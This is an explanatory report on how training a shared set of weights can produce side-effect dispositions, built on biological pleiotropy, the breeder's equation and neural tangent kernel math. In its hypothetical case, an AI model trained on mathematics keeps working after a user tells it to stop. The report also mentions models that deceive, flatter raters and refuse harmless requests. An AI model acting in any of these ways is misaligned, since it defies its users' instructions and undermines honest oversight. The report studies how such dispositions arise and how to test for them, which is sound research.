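# Shared parameters, pleiotropy and byproduct dispositions in neural networks

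## What it means for a trait to be a byproduct of training

In biology, pleiotropy means that a single gene affects several traits. When selection favours one of those traits, the others change with it, whether or not they benefit the organism. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, similarly store all their behaviours in one shared set of numbers, called parameters, so training that improves one behaviour can unintentionally alter another. Some of these behaviours matter for safety, such as whether a system refuses harmful requests or deceives its users. It is therefore useful to know how such side effects arise and how to distinguish them from behaviours that the training encouraged.

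### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model, a network that continues or answers text, has billions of them. After training, the weights stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and they change with the input. For example, a chemistry question and a request for a poem pass through the same weights but produce different activations.

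Training adjusts the weights using a measure of error called the loss. For a model learning to predict text, the loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.11 if it was 0.9.

A gradient step is one small correction of the weights. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly, and then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

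new weight = old weight − learning rate × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. A training run repeats the step many times on different batches of examples. The formula does not include the network's behaviour on inputs outside the batch.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, usually narrower dataset. A developer might fine-tune a general language model on instructions paired with good responses so that it follows instructions more reliably. Fine-tuning uses the same steps as the original training and updates the same weights.

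In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own answer instead of copying an example. A scoring procedure gives that answer a number (the reward), and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score may come from a program that checks the solution to a math problem, or from people's preferences between answers. Because the reward usually applies to the whole answer, a single update can make the answer's tone and layout more probable along with the reasoning that made it correct. Over many answers, these effects tend to cancel out for habits of style that occur equally often in good and bad answers, but not for habits that occur more often in good ones.

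Either method can serve as capability training, which is training whose data or reward concern only skill, such as solving mathematics or coding problems.

### What behaviour in training leaves open

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests or to deceive, and the word implies nothing about feelings. It includes what a system would do in situations that have not yet come up, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. A raised rate of false answers over many varied conversations, in which the system could have given true ones, would be some evidence of a disposition to deceive, but one false answer does not amount to such a disposition.

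Good performance in training does not determine which dispositions a model has, because many different settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well. Two networks can perform equally well on the training set, compute their answers in quite different ways, and then give different answers on new inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem under its usual name, underspecification. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences do not solve it because, according to the paper, both methods shape the data that the network learns from and affect its internal workings only indirectly.

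If the loss does not choose between two solutions, something else must. For one possible answer Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues turn to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics in which every solution u carries a penalty. After n training examples the penalty is approximately

n × loss(u) + λ(u) × log n

where λ(u) measures the complexity of the solution. The solution with the smaller penalty is the more probable one. When two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one wins. A simple solution can win even with a somewhat higher loss while n is small, although the first term grows faster than the second and eventually decides the matter. The theorem belongs to Bayesian inference, an idealised form of learning, and it is only a hypothesis that gradient steps follow the same pattern. If they do, a disposition could enter a model as part of the simplest solution to the training problem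 without ever having lowered the loss.

The same puzzle arises with animals. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) discusses the leopard frog, which shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that passes at the right distance and speed. Where these frogs evolved, such things were often enough flies, so the frog's behavior there fits "catches flies" and "snaps at small dark moving things" equally well. Observing it only in that environment can't show which description is right. But the frog also snaps at a pellet moving past it, which fits only the second description.

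### Selection for and selection of

In 1984, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished selection for a trait from selection of a trait, a distinction that helps define a byproduct. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) repeats his definition that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population. Selection of a trait means only that individuals with the trait are fitter on average than individuals without it, for whatever reason (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*).

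*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes a version of Sober's example of a child's toy. The toy has four platforms with holes that get smaller from the top platform to the bottom one. Balls of various sizes and colours start on the top platform, and after a good shake only the smallest, which happen to be green, have reached the bottom. There was selection for small size, because size determined which balls got through the holes. There was also selection of green balls, but no selection for being green, since a small red ball would have fallen just as far and a large green one would have stayed at the top.

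Traits that spread as byproducts can be harmful. Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, imagines zebras that are either fast or slow and either resistant or vulnerable to a disease. Fast and resistant zebras have a fitness of 4, fast and vulnerable ones 3, slow and resistant ones 2, and slow and vulnerable ones 1. Resistance is an advantage at either speed. But if every fast zebra in the herd is vulnerable and every slow one is resistant, the fast zebras take over, and vulnerability spreads even though it helps no zebra survive. Two traits can be correlated like this because one gene affects both (pleiotropy) or because separate genes sit close together on a chromosome (linkage).

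The toy sorts finished balls without changing them, whereas training changes the network itself. Luque objects to the toy even as a model of evolution, because natural selection can work without eliminating any individuals. In his alternative simulation, no balls die, but blue balls add two copies of themselves in each generation and red balls add one. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red, all the same size. There has been selection for being blue but not for size, so the distinction doesn't require a filter. It depends on causes, so we can also ask of a gradient step which property of the outputs lowered the loss or raised the reward, and what else the change in the weights brought with it. A byproduct disposition is one that training produced although nothing in the reward or loss favoured it.

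Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the distinction in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. On Sober's reading, they held that if two traits occur in exactly the same organisms, there is no fact about which one selection was for, since natural selection has no mind to prefer one and no laws settle the question. Fodor later denied that the book says this. Sober answers that selection for a trait is an ordinary causal relation, and that biologists can find such relations by experiment. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. To learn which effect matters, biologists could muffle the noise without changing the pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see how the animals fare. If two genes always occur together, a laboratory can knock out each one separately, then both.

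This reply seems right, and training is in one respect an easier case than evolution, because anyone can read a program that computes the reward and see what the score depends on. This is harder when human raters supply the reward, since their criteria are partly unstated. A developer who asked raters to favor accurate answers may have rewarded agreeable ones.

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) gives the best-known illustration of a byproduct. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left between rounded arches that support a dome. In St Mark's in Venice, the arches forced these spaces on the builders, and mosaicists then decorated them. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had made the spaces for them. The present use of a structure is therefore poor evidence of why it arose. Geometry makes spandrels unavoidable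 under such a dome, whereas the green of the small balls is avoidable, because a manufacturer could paint them any colour. Byproducts of training might be unavoidable or avoidable in the same way.

### The claim, and what would establish it

This report examines the claim that a capability and a disposition can depend on the same mechanism inside a network, such as a group of weights or a pattern of activations, so that rewarding gains in the capability also produces the disposition. This is a stronger claim than that training has side effects. Emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples, shows that side effects can be large, but it starts from bad examples, whereas capability training may contain nothing objectionable.

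An invented case makes the requirements easier to see. A developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on long mathematics problems and rewards only correct final answers. Afterwards the model solves more problems. It also tends to carry on with a task when a user tells it to stop. To show that this reluctance to stop came in through machinery shared with the mathematics, the developer would have to establish four things:

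1. The training did not reward the disposition, either directly or as a means to reward.
2. The disposition changed because of the training.
3. A mechanism shared with the capability carries the change.
4. The evidence excludes the rival causes, which are correlated training data, forgetting, and usefulness for the rewarded task.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because much depends on how one describes the disposition. Persistence probably helped with long problems, so training rewarded it as a means to solving them. Training did not reward continuing against a user's instruction, because no user interrupted the model during training. Whether the reluctance to stop is a byproduct or a rewarded habit appearing in a new situation depends on which description one adopts, which is the same problem as the frog and the fly. A developer would do best to fix the description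 before testing, then check whether training answers that showed the disposition scored better than answers that did not.

Comparing the model before and after training is a first step in testing the second condition, but it is not enough if other things also changed, such as the model's instructions or how testers graded its replies. Repeated runs also help, because a single run may drift by chance.

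Testing the third condition requires the kind of experiment Sober describes for genes. If researchers can find the weights or activations that carry the gain in mathematics, they can disable them and see whether the reluctance to stop also disappears. They should also try to remove each effect alone. Removing one without the other would suggest that the two effects depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. If both disappear together, the researchers still have to check that they have not simply damaged the network, since a damaged model may lose many behaviours at once.

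Three rival explanations remain. The first is correlated training data, where the examples displayed the disposition alongside the skill and the model learned both, much as linked genes are inherited together. The second is forgetting, where new training, whatever its subject, weakened something that earlier training had put in place, such as a habit of stopping on request. The third is usefulness for the rewarded task, where the disposition helped to earn the reward. In that case training selected for the disposition, and the first condition fails.

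Each rival explanation can be tested. If correlated data were responsible, removing the examples that display the disposition should remove the effect. (A disposition learned by imitating text is hardly a byproduct anyway, because the loss favours everything in the text, including its tone.) If forgetting were responsible, a similar amount of training on an unrelated subject should do about as much damage. Forgetting is the hardest of the three to distinguish from a byproduct because it also happens through shared weights, but the lost habit need not have anything to do with how the model does mathematics. If the disposition persists because it is useful, suppressing it during training should lower the reward.

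Gould and Lewontin describe a study that didn't test its explanation against an alternative. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning male became less aggressive with each presentation of the dummy, and Barash explained this as a defence against cuckoldry, which is no longer needed once the eggs are laid. But the male had also seen the dummy before and might have recognised it as a fake. Showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid would have separated the two explanations. When other researchers repeated the work with a related species, they found no such defence. Gould and Lewontin were criticising biologists who saw adaptations everywhere, but byproduct explanations are just as easy to make up. Several causes may also act in the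 same training run, in which case it is useful to estimate how much of the change each one explains.

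## Pleiotropy and antagonistic pleiotropy in biology

The German geneticist Ludwig Plate formally defined pleiotropy in 1910, but it had been noticed long before. Gregor Mendel observed that some of his garden peas had brown seed coats, violet flowers and spots in the leaf axils, while others had white seed coats, white flowers and no spots. He thought a single hereditary factor controlled all three traits (Zhang, 2023, *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*). Medicine offers many other examples. The mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, which is mainly a lung disease, also make men infertile.

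Pleiotropy is concordant if a mutation pushes two traits in the same direction and antagonistic if it pushes them in opposite directions, with direction usually judged by the effect on fitness. For example, a mutation that makes an animal mature earlier but leaves it less fertile is antagonistically pleiotropic.

### Three senses of the word

Whether a gene "affects several traits" depends on what one counts. Paaby and Rockman, in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, distinguish three senses:

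- Molecular gene pleiotropy concerns how many functions a gene has. Serum albumin, a protein in mammalian blood, binds fatty acids and also takes part in the oxidation of nitric oxide.
- Developmental pleiotropy concerns how many features of the organism a mutation changes, whether or not those changes affect survival or reproduction.
- Selectional pleiotropy concerns how many separate components of fitness a mutation affects, such as reproduction early in life and reproduction late in life.

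A gene or mutation can be pleiotropic in one sense and not in another. A gene may have two functions while a particular mutation damages only one of them. A mutation that changes only one feature of the body, such as metabolic rate, is still pleiotropic in the selectional sense if it helps an animal reproduce when young and hinders it when old. Evidence about one sense may therefore be of little use in judging the others.

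One function can also serve several purposes. The yeast gene *HIS7* encodes an enzyme with a single catalytic activity, which the cell uses to build both histidine and purines. Zhang reports that more pleiotropic yeast genes had no more molecular functions than other yeast genes, but took part in more biological processes. Pleiotropy in yeast therefore seems to come mostly from reusing one function.

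Geneticists also classify pleiotropy by how a mutation leads to its effects. In horizontal pleiotropy, the mutation affects each trait separately. Mutations that shorten the protein αB-crystallin, for example, can cause both cataracts and heart disease, because the protein has apparently unrelated functions in the eye and the heart. In vertical pleiotropy, one effect leads to the next. In sickle-cell disease, the mutation deforms red blood cells, the deformed cells flow poorly through small vessels, and tissues lose their blood supply.

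Researchers can test whether a mutation affects one trait through another by holding the second trait constant and seeing whether the first still changes. Zhang gives the example of a mutation that makes high blood pressure more likely and also shortens life. If carriers live as long as non-carriers with similar blood pressure, the mutation shortens life only through its effect on blood pressure. If the gap in lifespan stays the same, the mutation must act by another route, and if the gap shrinks without closing, both routes contribute. Controlling blood pressure would protect carriers fully in the first case and not at all in the second.

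### Linkage and how to break it

Mendel's peas would have looked much the same if separate genes for seed coat and flower colour had lain side by side on a chromosome. Paired chromosomes exchange segments before a parent passes one of them on. This exchange, called recombination, often separates genes that are far apart but rarely those that are close together, so nearby genes tend to be inherited together. This linkage, like pleiotropy, creates genetic correlations between traits. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* adds that migration, chance and a preference for similar mates can also keep particular versions of separate genes together.

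A breeding experiment can distinguish a single gene that affects both traits from two neighbouring genes that are usually inherited together. Suppose a breeder crosses brown-coated, violet-flowered peas with white-coated, white-flowered ones, then crosses the hybrids back to the white kind. If a single gene controls both traits, every offspring should resemble one of the two original kinds, apart from rare new mutations. If two neighbouring genes control them and recombination separates the genes 1% of the time, about ten in every 1,000 offspring will have a brown coat with white flowers or a white coat with violet ones. The breeder can then grow a line from these plants in which the original association no longer holds.

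Finding mixed plants is more informative than finding none. Even if recombination separated the genes 0.3% of the time, about one experiment in twenty would produce no mixed plants among 1,000 offspring. The absence of mixed plants therefore never proves pleiotropy, although it makes linkage less plausible as the cross gets larger.

The same difficulty affects surveys that look for stretches of chromosome associated with a trait. When two traits are associated with the same stretch, geneticists call this statistical pleiotropy, because the stretch may contain one gene that affects both traits or several genes that each affect one. Zhang prefers disabling a single gene and comparing the altered organisms with otherwise identical ones, because this avoids the problem.

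Paaby and Rockman doubt that the distinction between pleiotropy and linkage matters much in the long run, because evolution can undo both. Recombination breaks up linked genes, while further mutations can weaken a pleiotropic effect. Sometimes a gene duplicates and the copies specialise. In a leaf-eating monkey, for example, one copy of a gene for an RNA-digesting enzyme became better at digesting food in the acidic gut, while the other kept an activity that probably helps against viruses. Nine changes to the first copy each reduced its antiviral activity, so evolution could hardly have made them while the animal had only one copy. Linkage can last a very long time where chromosomes do not recombine, as on much of the Y chromosome, so which association lasts longer depends on the case. A breeder who wants to improve one trait quickly still needs to know whether linkage or pleiotropy is the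 obstacle.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict how much a single trait will improve in one generation by multiplying the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the herd average by the trait's heritability, the share of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. If the parents exceed the average by 10 units and the heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average about 3 units more than the last.

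Russell Lande extended this to several traits in 1979, in an equation that Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) give as

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists the selection gradient for each trait, which measures how steeply relative fitness rises with that trait when the other measured traits stay the same. G is a matrix of genetic variances and covariances. Its diagonal entries give the heritable variation in each trait, and the other entries show how far the inherited influences on two traits vary together.

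Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, distinguish selection from the response to it. Selection acts on animals' traits, whatever their genetic basis, and its effect appears within a generation. The change from one generation to the next depends on genetic variation. In the equation Δz̄ = Gβ, β describes selection, and G, the matrix of additive genetic variances and covariances, converts it into a response.

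For two traits, the equation becomes

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1, their genetic covariance is 0.6, and selection acts only on the first trait, with a gradient of 0.5. The first trait then rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second has no effect on fitness, but it still rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is called a correlated response. In Sober's terms, there was selection for the first trait but only selection of the second.

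Suppose a breeder wants to keep the second trait unchanged. Selection on it must cancel the correlated response, so 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × β₂ = 0, which gives β₂ = −0.3. Because of the covariance, this opposing selection also reduces the gain in the first trait from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32, a loss of 36%. The loss would be 81% with a covariance of 0.9 and 100% with a covariance of 1. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, describes the general pattern, in which G scales the response and deflects it from the direction of fastest increase in fitness.

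A covariance in G may come from linkage or pleiotropy, so we cannot tell from a correlated response alone which one caused it. Pleiotropy can also be present when the covariance is zero. If one gene raises both traits and another with equally large effects raises the first but lowers the second, their contributions to the covariance cancel. The equation also covers only measured traits. A selection gradient can separate direct selection on a trait from selection on the measured traits correlated with it, but if the trait that matters to fitness was not measured, a correlated trait may appear to be the target of selection.

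### Williams's explanation of ageing

Ageing is puzzling because natural selection ought to favour mutations that let animals reproduce for longer. In the best-known use of antagonistic pleiotropy, the biologist George Williams proposed in 1957 that some mutations spread because they help early in life, even though they do damage later.

The argument depends on selection weakening with age. For example, if an animal has a 20% chance of dying from accidents or predators each year, whatever its age, and raises one young in every year it survives, it will raise four young on average. A mutation might let it raise two young in its first year but kill it after its tenth. The extra young adds 0.8 to the average, since 80% of animals survive the first year. The early death subtracts only 0.43, because only about 11% would have survived ten years anyway. Carriers therefore raise more young than non-carriers,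 and the mutation spreads. If it killed them after the third year instead, they would lose about 2.05 young on average, and selection would remove it.

Huntington's disease may be a real example of antagonistic pleiotropy. Its symptoms typically appear after the reproductive years, and Zhang cites evidence that the mutations responsible also increase fertility.

Peter Medawar had already proposed that harmful mutations with late effects accumulate by chance, because selection is too weak at advanced ages to remove them. Such mutations need not bring any early benefit. The two accounts are compatible, but only Williams's predicts that selection favours some of the mutations that make us age.

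Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, tested Williams's account using genetic and health data from 276,406 unrelated people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank. They took 583 genetic variants that earlier studies had associated with reproductive traits, such as the age at which people first had sex or a child, and tested whether the variants that favoured earlier or greater reproduction also lowered the chance of surviving to 76.

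Of the 583 variants, 123 affected survival significantly. In 98 of these, the version that favoured reproduction reduced survival, and in 25 it improved it. For comparison, the researchers drew 100 sets of 583 random variants with similar frequencies. On average, each set contained 13 variants that would have counted as antagonistic and 12 that affected survival significantly but would not have. The effect on survival was modest. Among the third of people with the strongest genetic tendency towards an early first child, 80.0% survived to 76, compared with 83.9% of the third with the weakest tendency.

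Long and Zhang also compared people with the same number of children, and the negative relationship remained. The strain of having more children therefore can't fully explain it, which suggests that some of the pleiotropy is horizontal. To look for selection, they tracked how common the 98 antagonistic variants were among people born between 1940 and 1969. The version that favoured reproduction became significantly more common in 12 cases and less common in 2. Only 6 of these 14 changes passed a further check against chance, and all 6 were increases.

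The evidence for antagonistic associations is strong, but the mechanism remains fairly uncertain. Some of the associations may be due to neighbouring variants, and others may have social causes. Long and Zhang suggest, for example, that a variant which reduces educational attainment could lead people to have children earlier and die younger. The evidence for recent selection is weaker, because successive birth cohorts are not parents and their children, and because UK Biobank participants are healthier than the general population. Researchers can select laboratory animals for early reproduction and see whether life span falls as a correlated response, but, as *Genetic links between post-reproductive lifespan and family size in Framingham* points out, they cannot run that experiment on people.

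### Fisher's model and the cost of complexity

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed a geometric model of mutations that change many traits at once. Each trait is a dimension of a space, and an organism is a point in that space. Another point represents the best combination of traits, and fitness depends only on the organism's distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a certain distance in a random direction. A random direction almost always has some component along every axis, so in this model nearly every mutation changes every trait at least a little.

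If the organism is at distance z from the best point and a mutation moves it by r, at an angle θ to the direct route, its new distance follows from

new distance² = z² + r² − 2zr cos θ

The mutation helps only if cos θ is greater than r/(2z). With n traits, the cosine for a random direction averages zero and typically has size 1/√n, so adding traits makes a random step more likely to be nearly perpendicular to the direction of the best point. If a mutation is one fifth as long as the distance to the best point, the cosine must exceed 0.1. The chance of that is about 38% with 10 traits, 16% with 100, and below 0.1% with 1,000.

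H. Allen Orr calculated in 2000 that the rate of adaptation in Fisher's model falls steeply as the number of traits grows. If so, complex organisms should adapt more slowly than simple ones, an effect biologists call the cost of complexity.

Zhang argues that Orr overestimated this cost. Orr assumed that every mutation affects every trait, and also that its total effect is the same size however many traits it touches. More generally, one can write the total effect as

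T = a × nᵇ

where n is the number of traits the mutation affects. Orr's assumption amounts to setting b at 0. If b is 0.5, the effect on each trait stays the same as n rises, and if b is larger, mutations that affect more traits also affect each of them more strongly. Researchers have estimated b at 0.60 for the shape of yeast cells and 0.72 for a set of traits in the plant *Arabidopsis*. With values above 0.5, adaptation is fastest at some intermediate degree of pleiotropy, because the larger effects partly make up for the lower chance of a helpful direction.

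It is less clear what should count as a dimension in Fisher's model. Paaby and Rockman point out that the model's axes are independent directions of selection, measured by their effect on fitness, rather than the bone lengths and growth rates that biologists record. Estimates of the number of these axes have been as low as two for worms, flies and cows. The number of measured traits therefore can't simply be used as n, the number of dimensions in the model.

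### How many traits a gene affects

Large genetic surveys have tried to count the traits directly. Some of the results Zhang compiled from several species appear below. The surveys of natural variants associate stretches of DNA with traits, so they measure statistical pleiotropy. The others disable or suppress genes one at a time.

| Survey reported by Zhang | Traits measured | Median number affected |
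|---|---:|---:|
| Natural variants, mouse skeleton | 70 | 6 |
| Natural variants, stickleback body shape | 54 | 1 |
| Natural variants, human genes | 558 | 5 |
| Deleted genes, yeast cell shape | 279 | 7 |
| Suppressed genes, nematode embryos | 44 | 4 |
| Disabled genes, mouse | 308 | 6 |

In each survey, most genes or regions affected a few traits and a few affected many. The two most pleiotropic human genes were each associated with 123 traits. In the yeast, nematode and mouse data, some groups of genes affected the same groups of traits far more often than they would if genes and traits were paired at random. This supports the hypothesis of modular pleiotropy, which holds that a mutation mostly affects traits in the same functional complex.

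Other biologists hold that pleiotropy is universal. They argue that all the genes in a cell share a supply of building materials and machinery, so changing any one should disturb all the others at least slightly. Zhang, who has argued against this view for years, objects that nobody could refute it, because whenever an experiment finds no effect on a trait, a defender can reply that the effect was too small to detect.

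Paaby and Rockman agree that the strictest version is untestable, but they do not accept that the surveys show pleiotropy is limited. The yeast survey left out 1,105 genes because deleting any of them kills the cell. If death counts as a change in every trait, these genes form a second cluster at the maximum number of traits, in addition to the many genes that affect few or none. From the same nematode data, one team calculated an average of 4.6 defects per gene and called pleiotropy low, while another calculated 7 and called it extensive. A third group simulated data with pervasive pleiotropy and found that the usual statistical method could still make it look restricted.

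The low medians are probably partly a result of weak tests, as Zhang also allows. But the universal and modular hypotheses are partly compatible, because a mutation may have tiny effects on almost every trait and substantial effects on a few related ones. Paaby and Rockman propose a testable form of universal pleiotropy, in which each mutation can affect any trait by an amount that varies and may be zero. Researchers could then compare the spread of effect sizes that each hypothesis predicts. For most practical purposes, knowing the size of an effect is more useful than knowing whether it is exactly zero.

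### The farm foxes

The Russian farm-fox experiment is the most famous claimed example of a correlated response. In the 1950s the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to test whether selection for tameness alone could produce other features common in domestic animals. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms and bred those that showed the least fear of a hand put into the cage. According to the usual account, which *The domestication of the larynx* repeats, white spots, floppy ears and curly tails appeared within a few generations although nobody had selected for them.

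These features belong to the domestication syndrome, a set of traits that domestic mammals supposedly share. One proposed explanation is pleiotropy in the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo that later contribute to many tissues. On this hypothesis, selection for tameness favoured mild defects in these cells, which also changed the coat, ears and skull.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) challenged the usual account of Belyaev's fox experiment. His foxes were not wild, because their ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century and had selected some for white markings. A 1922 photograph shows a farmer on Prince Edward Island holding an apparently tame fox. White spotting and floppy ears had also occurred in Canada before Belyaev began.

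Lord and colleagues argued that a trait should meet three conditions to count as part of the syndrome. It should appear or rise rapidly when selection for tameness begins, be significantly more common in the selected population than in the unselected one, and be more common in the tamer animals within the selected population. They found no trait that met all three conditions in the foxes. White spotting occurred in 12% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%, but no one had reported whether the foxes with these traits were tamer. Delayed raising of the ears was very rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%.

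The Canadian origin of the traits does not by itself refute a correlated response. The breeder's equation describes changes in existing variation, so selection for tameness could have made an old coat pattern more common. The history does rule out the popular story that selection created these traits from nothing in ten generations. Chance is a more serious problem for the correlated-response explanation, because both fox populations descended from few animals, and gene frequencies in small populations can change greatly without selection. Belyaev's team also knew which traits they hoped to see, which could have influenced their choice of animals. The longer breeding season of the selected foxes may have a simpler cause, since stress limits breeding in captivity and tame foxes are less stressed.

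Lyudmila Trut, who has worked on the experiment since it began and later led it, disputes this challenge, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. She acknowledges that under 10% of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but consider the criteria too restrictive. They would define the syndrome by the traits domestic animals share, without requiring a causal link to tameness. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that even the shared traits are doubtful, because many comparisons use modern breeds or the wrong wild relatives. In any case, a list of shared traits would not show that selection for tameness produced them.

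Genetic evidence for the neural crest explanation is also thin. A study of the foxes pointed to changes in several genes that are active in neural crest cells, but *The neural crest cell hypothesis* notes that these genes also help build the nervous system and much else. Selection on behaviour could have changed them without involving the neural crest.

A better test would be to cross tame and unselected animals and see whether white spots and tameness still go together in later generations. Researchers who mapped the genes of rats selected for tameness found that white spotting was not inherited with the less fearful behaviour. The mapping studies of the foxes had not addressed the question when Lord and colleagues wrote.

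## How one training step changes answers to other questions

A few lines of algebra give approximately how much a gradient step changes a neural network's output on any input, including inputs the step didn't use. The calculation requires only the weights and the inputs, whereas breeders have to measure related animals to estimate which traits will change together.

### The first-order formula

Suppose a network turns each input x into a single number f(x), and a training step uses one input, a. We want to know how that step affects f(b), the output for a different input b.

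The output gradient ∇f(a) lists, for every weight, how much f(a) would rise per unit increase in that weight. The loss on a depends on the weights only through f(a). If g is the change in loss per unit change in f(a), a gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δw = −η × g × ∇f(a)

To find the effect on b, multiply each weight's change by that weight's effect on f(b), then add up the results over all the weights:

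Δf(b) ≈ −η × [∇f(b) · ∇f(a)] × g

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the products. This inner product of output gradients is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

The formula is approximate because a weight's effect on the output changes slightly as the weights move. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the same result for networks that choose between several answers, and shows that the error grows with the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the predicted change and cuts the error to about a quarter.

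For example, suppose a model has two weights and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The output gradient for any input is then the input itself, so the kernel for the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Suppose also that both weights start at zero, the correct output for the first input is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, so g is −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a step on the first input raises w₁ by 0.5 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The first output rises by 0.5 and the second by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, although the step did not use the second input.

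If the second input were (0, 1), the kernel would be zero and its output would not change. If it were (−0.6, 0.8), the kernel would be −0.6 and its output would fall by 0.3. The sign of the kernel shows only whether the two outputs move in the same direction or in opposite directions. Whether the change improves the second output depends on the correct answer for that input.

Two outputs can depend on the same weights and still have a kernel of zero. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), both outputs depend on both weights, but the two weights' contributions to the kernel cancel. Similarly, the genetic covariance between two traits can be zero despite pleiotropy when the contributions of different genes cancel.

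### Conflict between tasks

Engineers who train one network on several tasks have long had to deal with the way training on one task affects the others. Learning to recognise one kind of object may make a network better or worse at recognising another. Two tasks conflict when a gradient step that lowers the loss on one raises the loss on the other. To first order, this happens when the inner product of their loss gradients is negative.

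In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed gradient surgery, a method for training on tasks whose gradients conflict. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is −0.6. Surgery changes the first to (0.64, 0.48), which has an inner product of zero with the second. A small step along it no longer harms the second task, but progress on the first task falls by 36%. A breeder who selects on one trait while holding another constant loses the same share of progress when both genetic variances are 1 and the genetic covariance is 0.6, because the geometry is the same.

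Yu and colleagues argued that conflict between two tasks' gradients does the most damage when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. Gradient surgery works by comparing the tasks' gradients, so it can only protect tasks whose losses the developer measures.

### What fine-tuning does to similar answers

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapt the first-order formula to this case. For a single token, it becomes

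change in log-probabilities for b ≈ −η × A × K × (predicted − correct probabilities for a)

The last factor measures how wrong the model is about a, so a well-learned example has little influence. K is the kernel, now a table with a row and a column for each token, because raising one token's score on a may affect a different token's score on b. A depends only on the model's current predictions for b and adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to one.

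Computing the whole kernel is impractical for a large model. With 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gradients for a single position in a text would contain 224 trillion numbers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study models that refuse harmless requests. It analyzes only the first token of each answer and approximates the kernel to avoid running out of memory.

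Ren trained a network for one step on an image of a handwritten 4. This made the network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but hardly affected its predictions for a 0. The kernel between 4s and 9s is large, presumably because the two look alike. Over many steps these influences accumulated, and the network came to confuse particular pairs of digits, although the pattern faded near the end of training.

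Other examples can influence a network's prediction for an example more than its own label does for a while. In an artificial dataset with three classes, Ren tracked a network's predictions for examples whose labels disagreed with those of similar examples. The predictions first moved towards the labels of the similar examples, and only later towards the examples' own labels. As the network learned the other examples, their errors shrank and so did their influence, so each example's own error then had the larger effect.

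Ren and Sutherland looked for similar effects in six language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 questions with preferred answers, and every 25 updates they measured the log-probability of various answers to 500 of those questions. The trained answers became steadily more likely. Rephrased versions of them, less preferred answers to the same questions, and even unrelated English sentences became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute the early rise to shared influence through the kernel. They say this influence weakens as the model's error on the trained answers shrinks, and the other answers then become less likely because all the probabilities must add up to one.

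A trained answer with its words shuffled became less likely from the start of training. It contains the same words as the original, so vocabulary alone cannot explain why the other answers became more likely early on. Word order, or the grammar and meaning that depend on it, must also have mattered.

Preferred answers to other questions in the training set became more likely throughout. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. This is plausible, but an answer with a log-probability of around −130 is still extremely unlikely after a modest rise, so this measurement alone does not show that users would see such answers. The model was also trained on these answers, which is a more direct cause of their rise than spillover from other examples.

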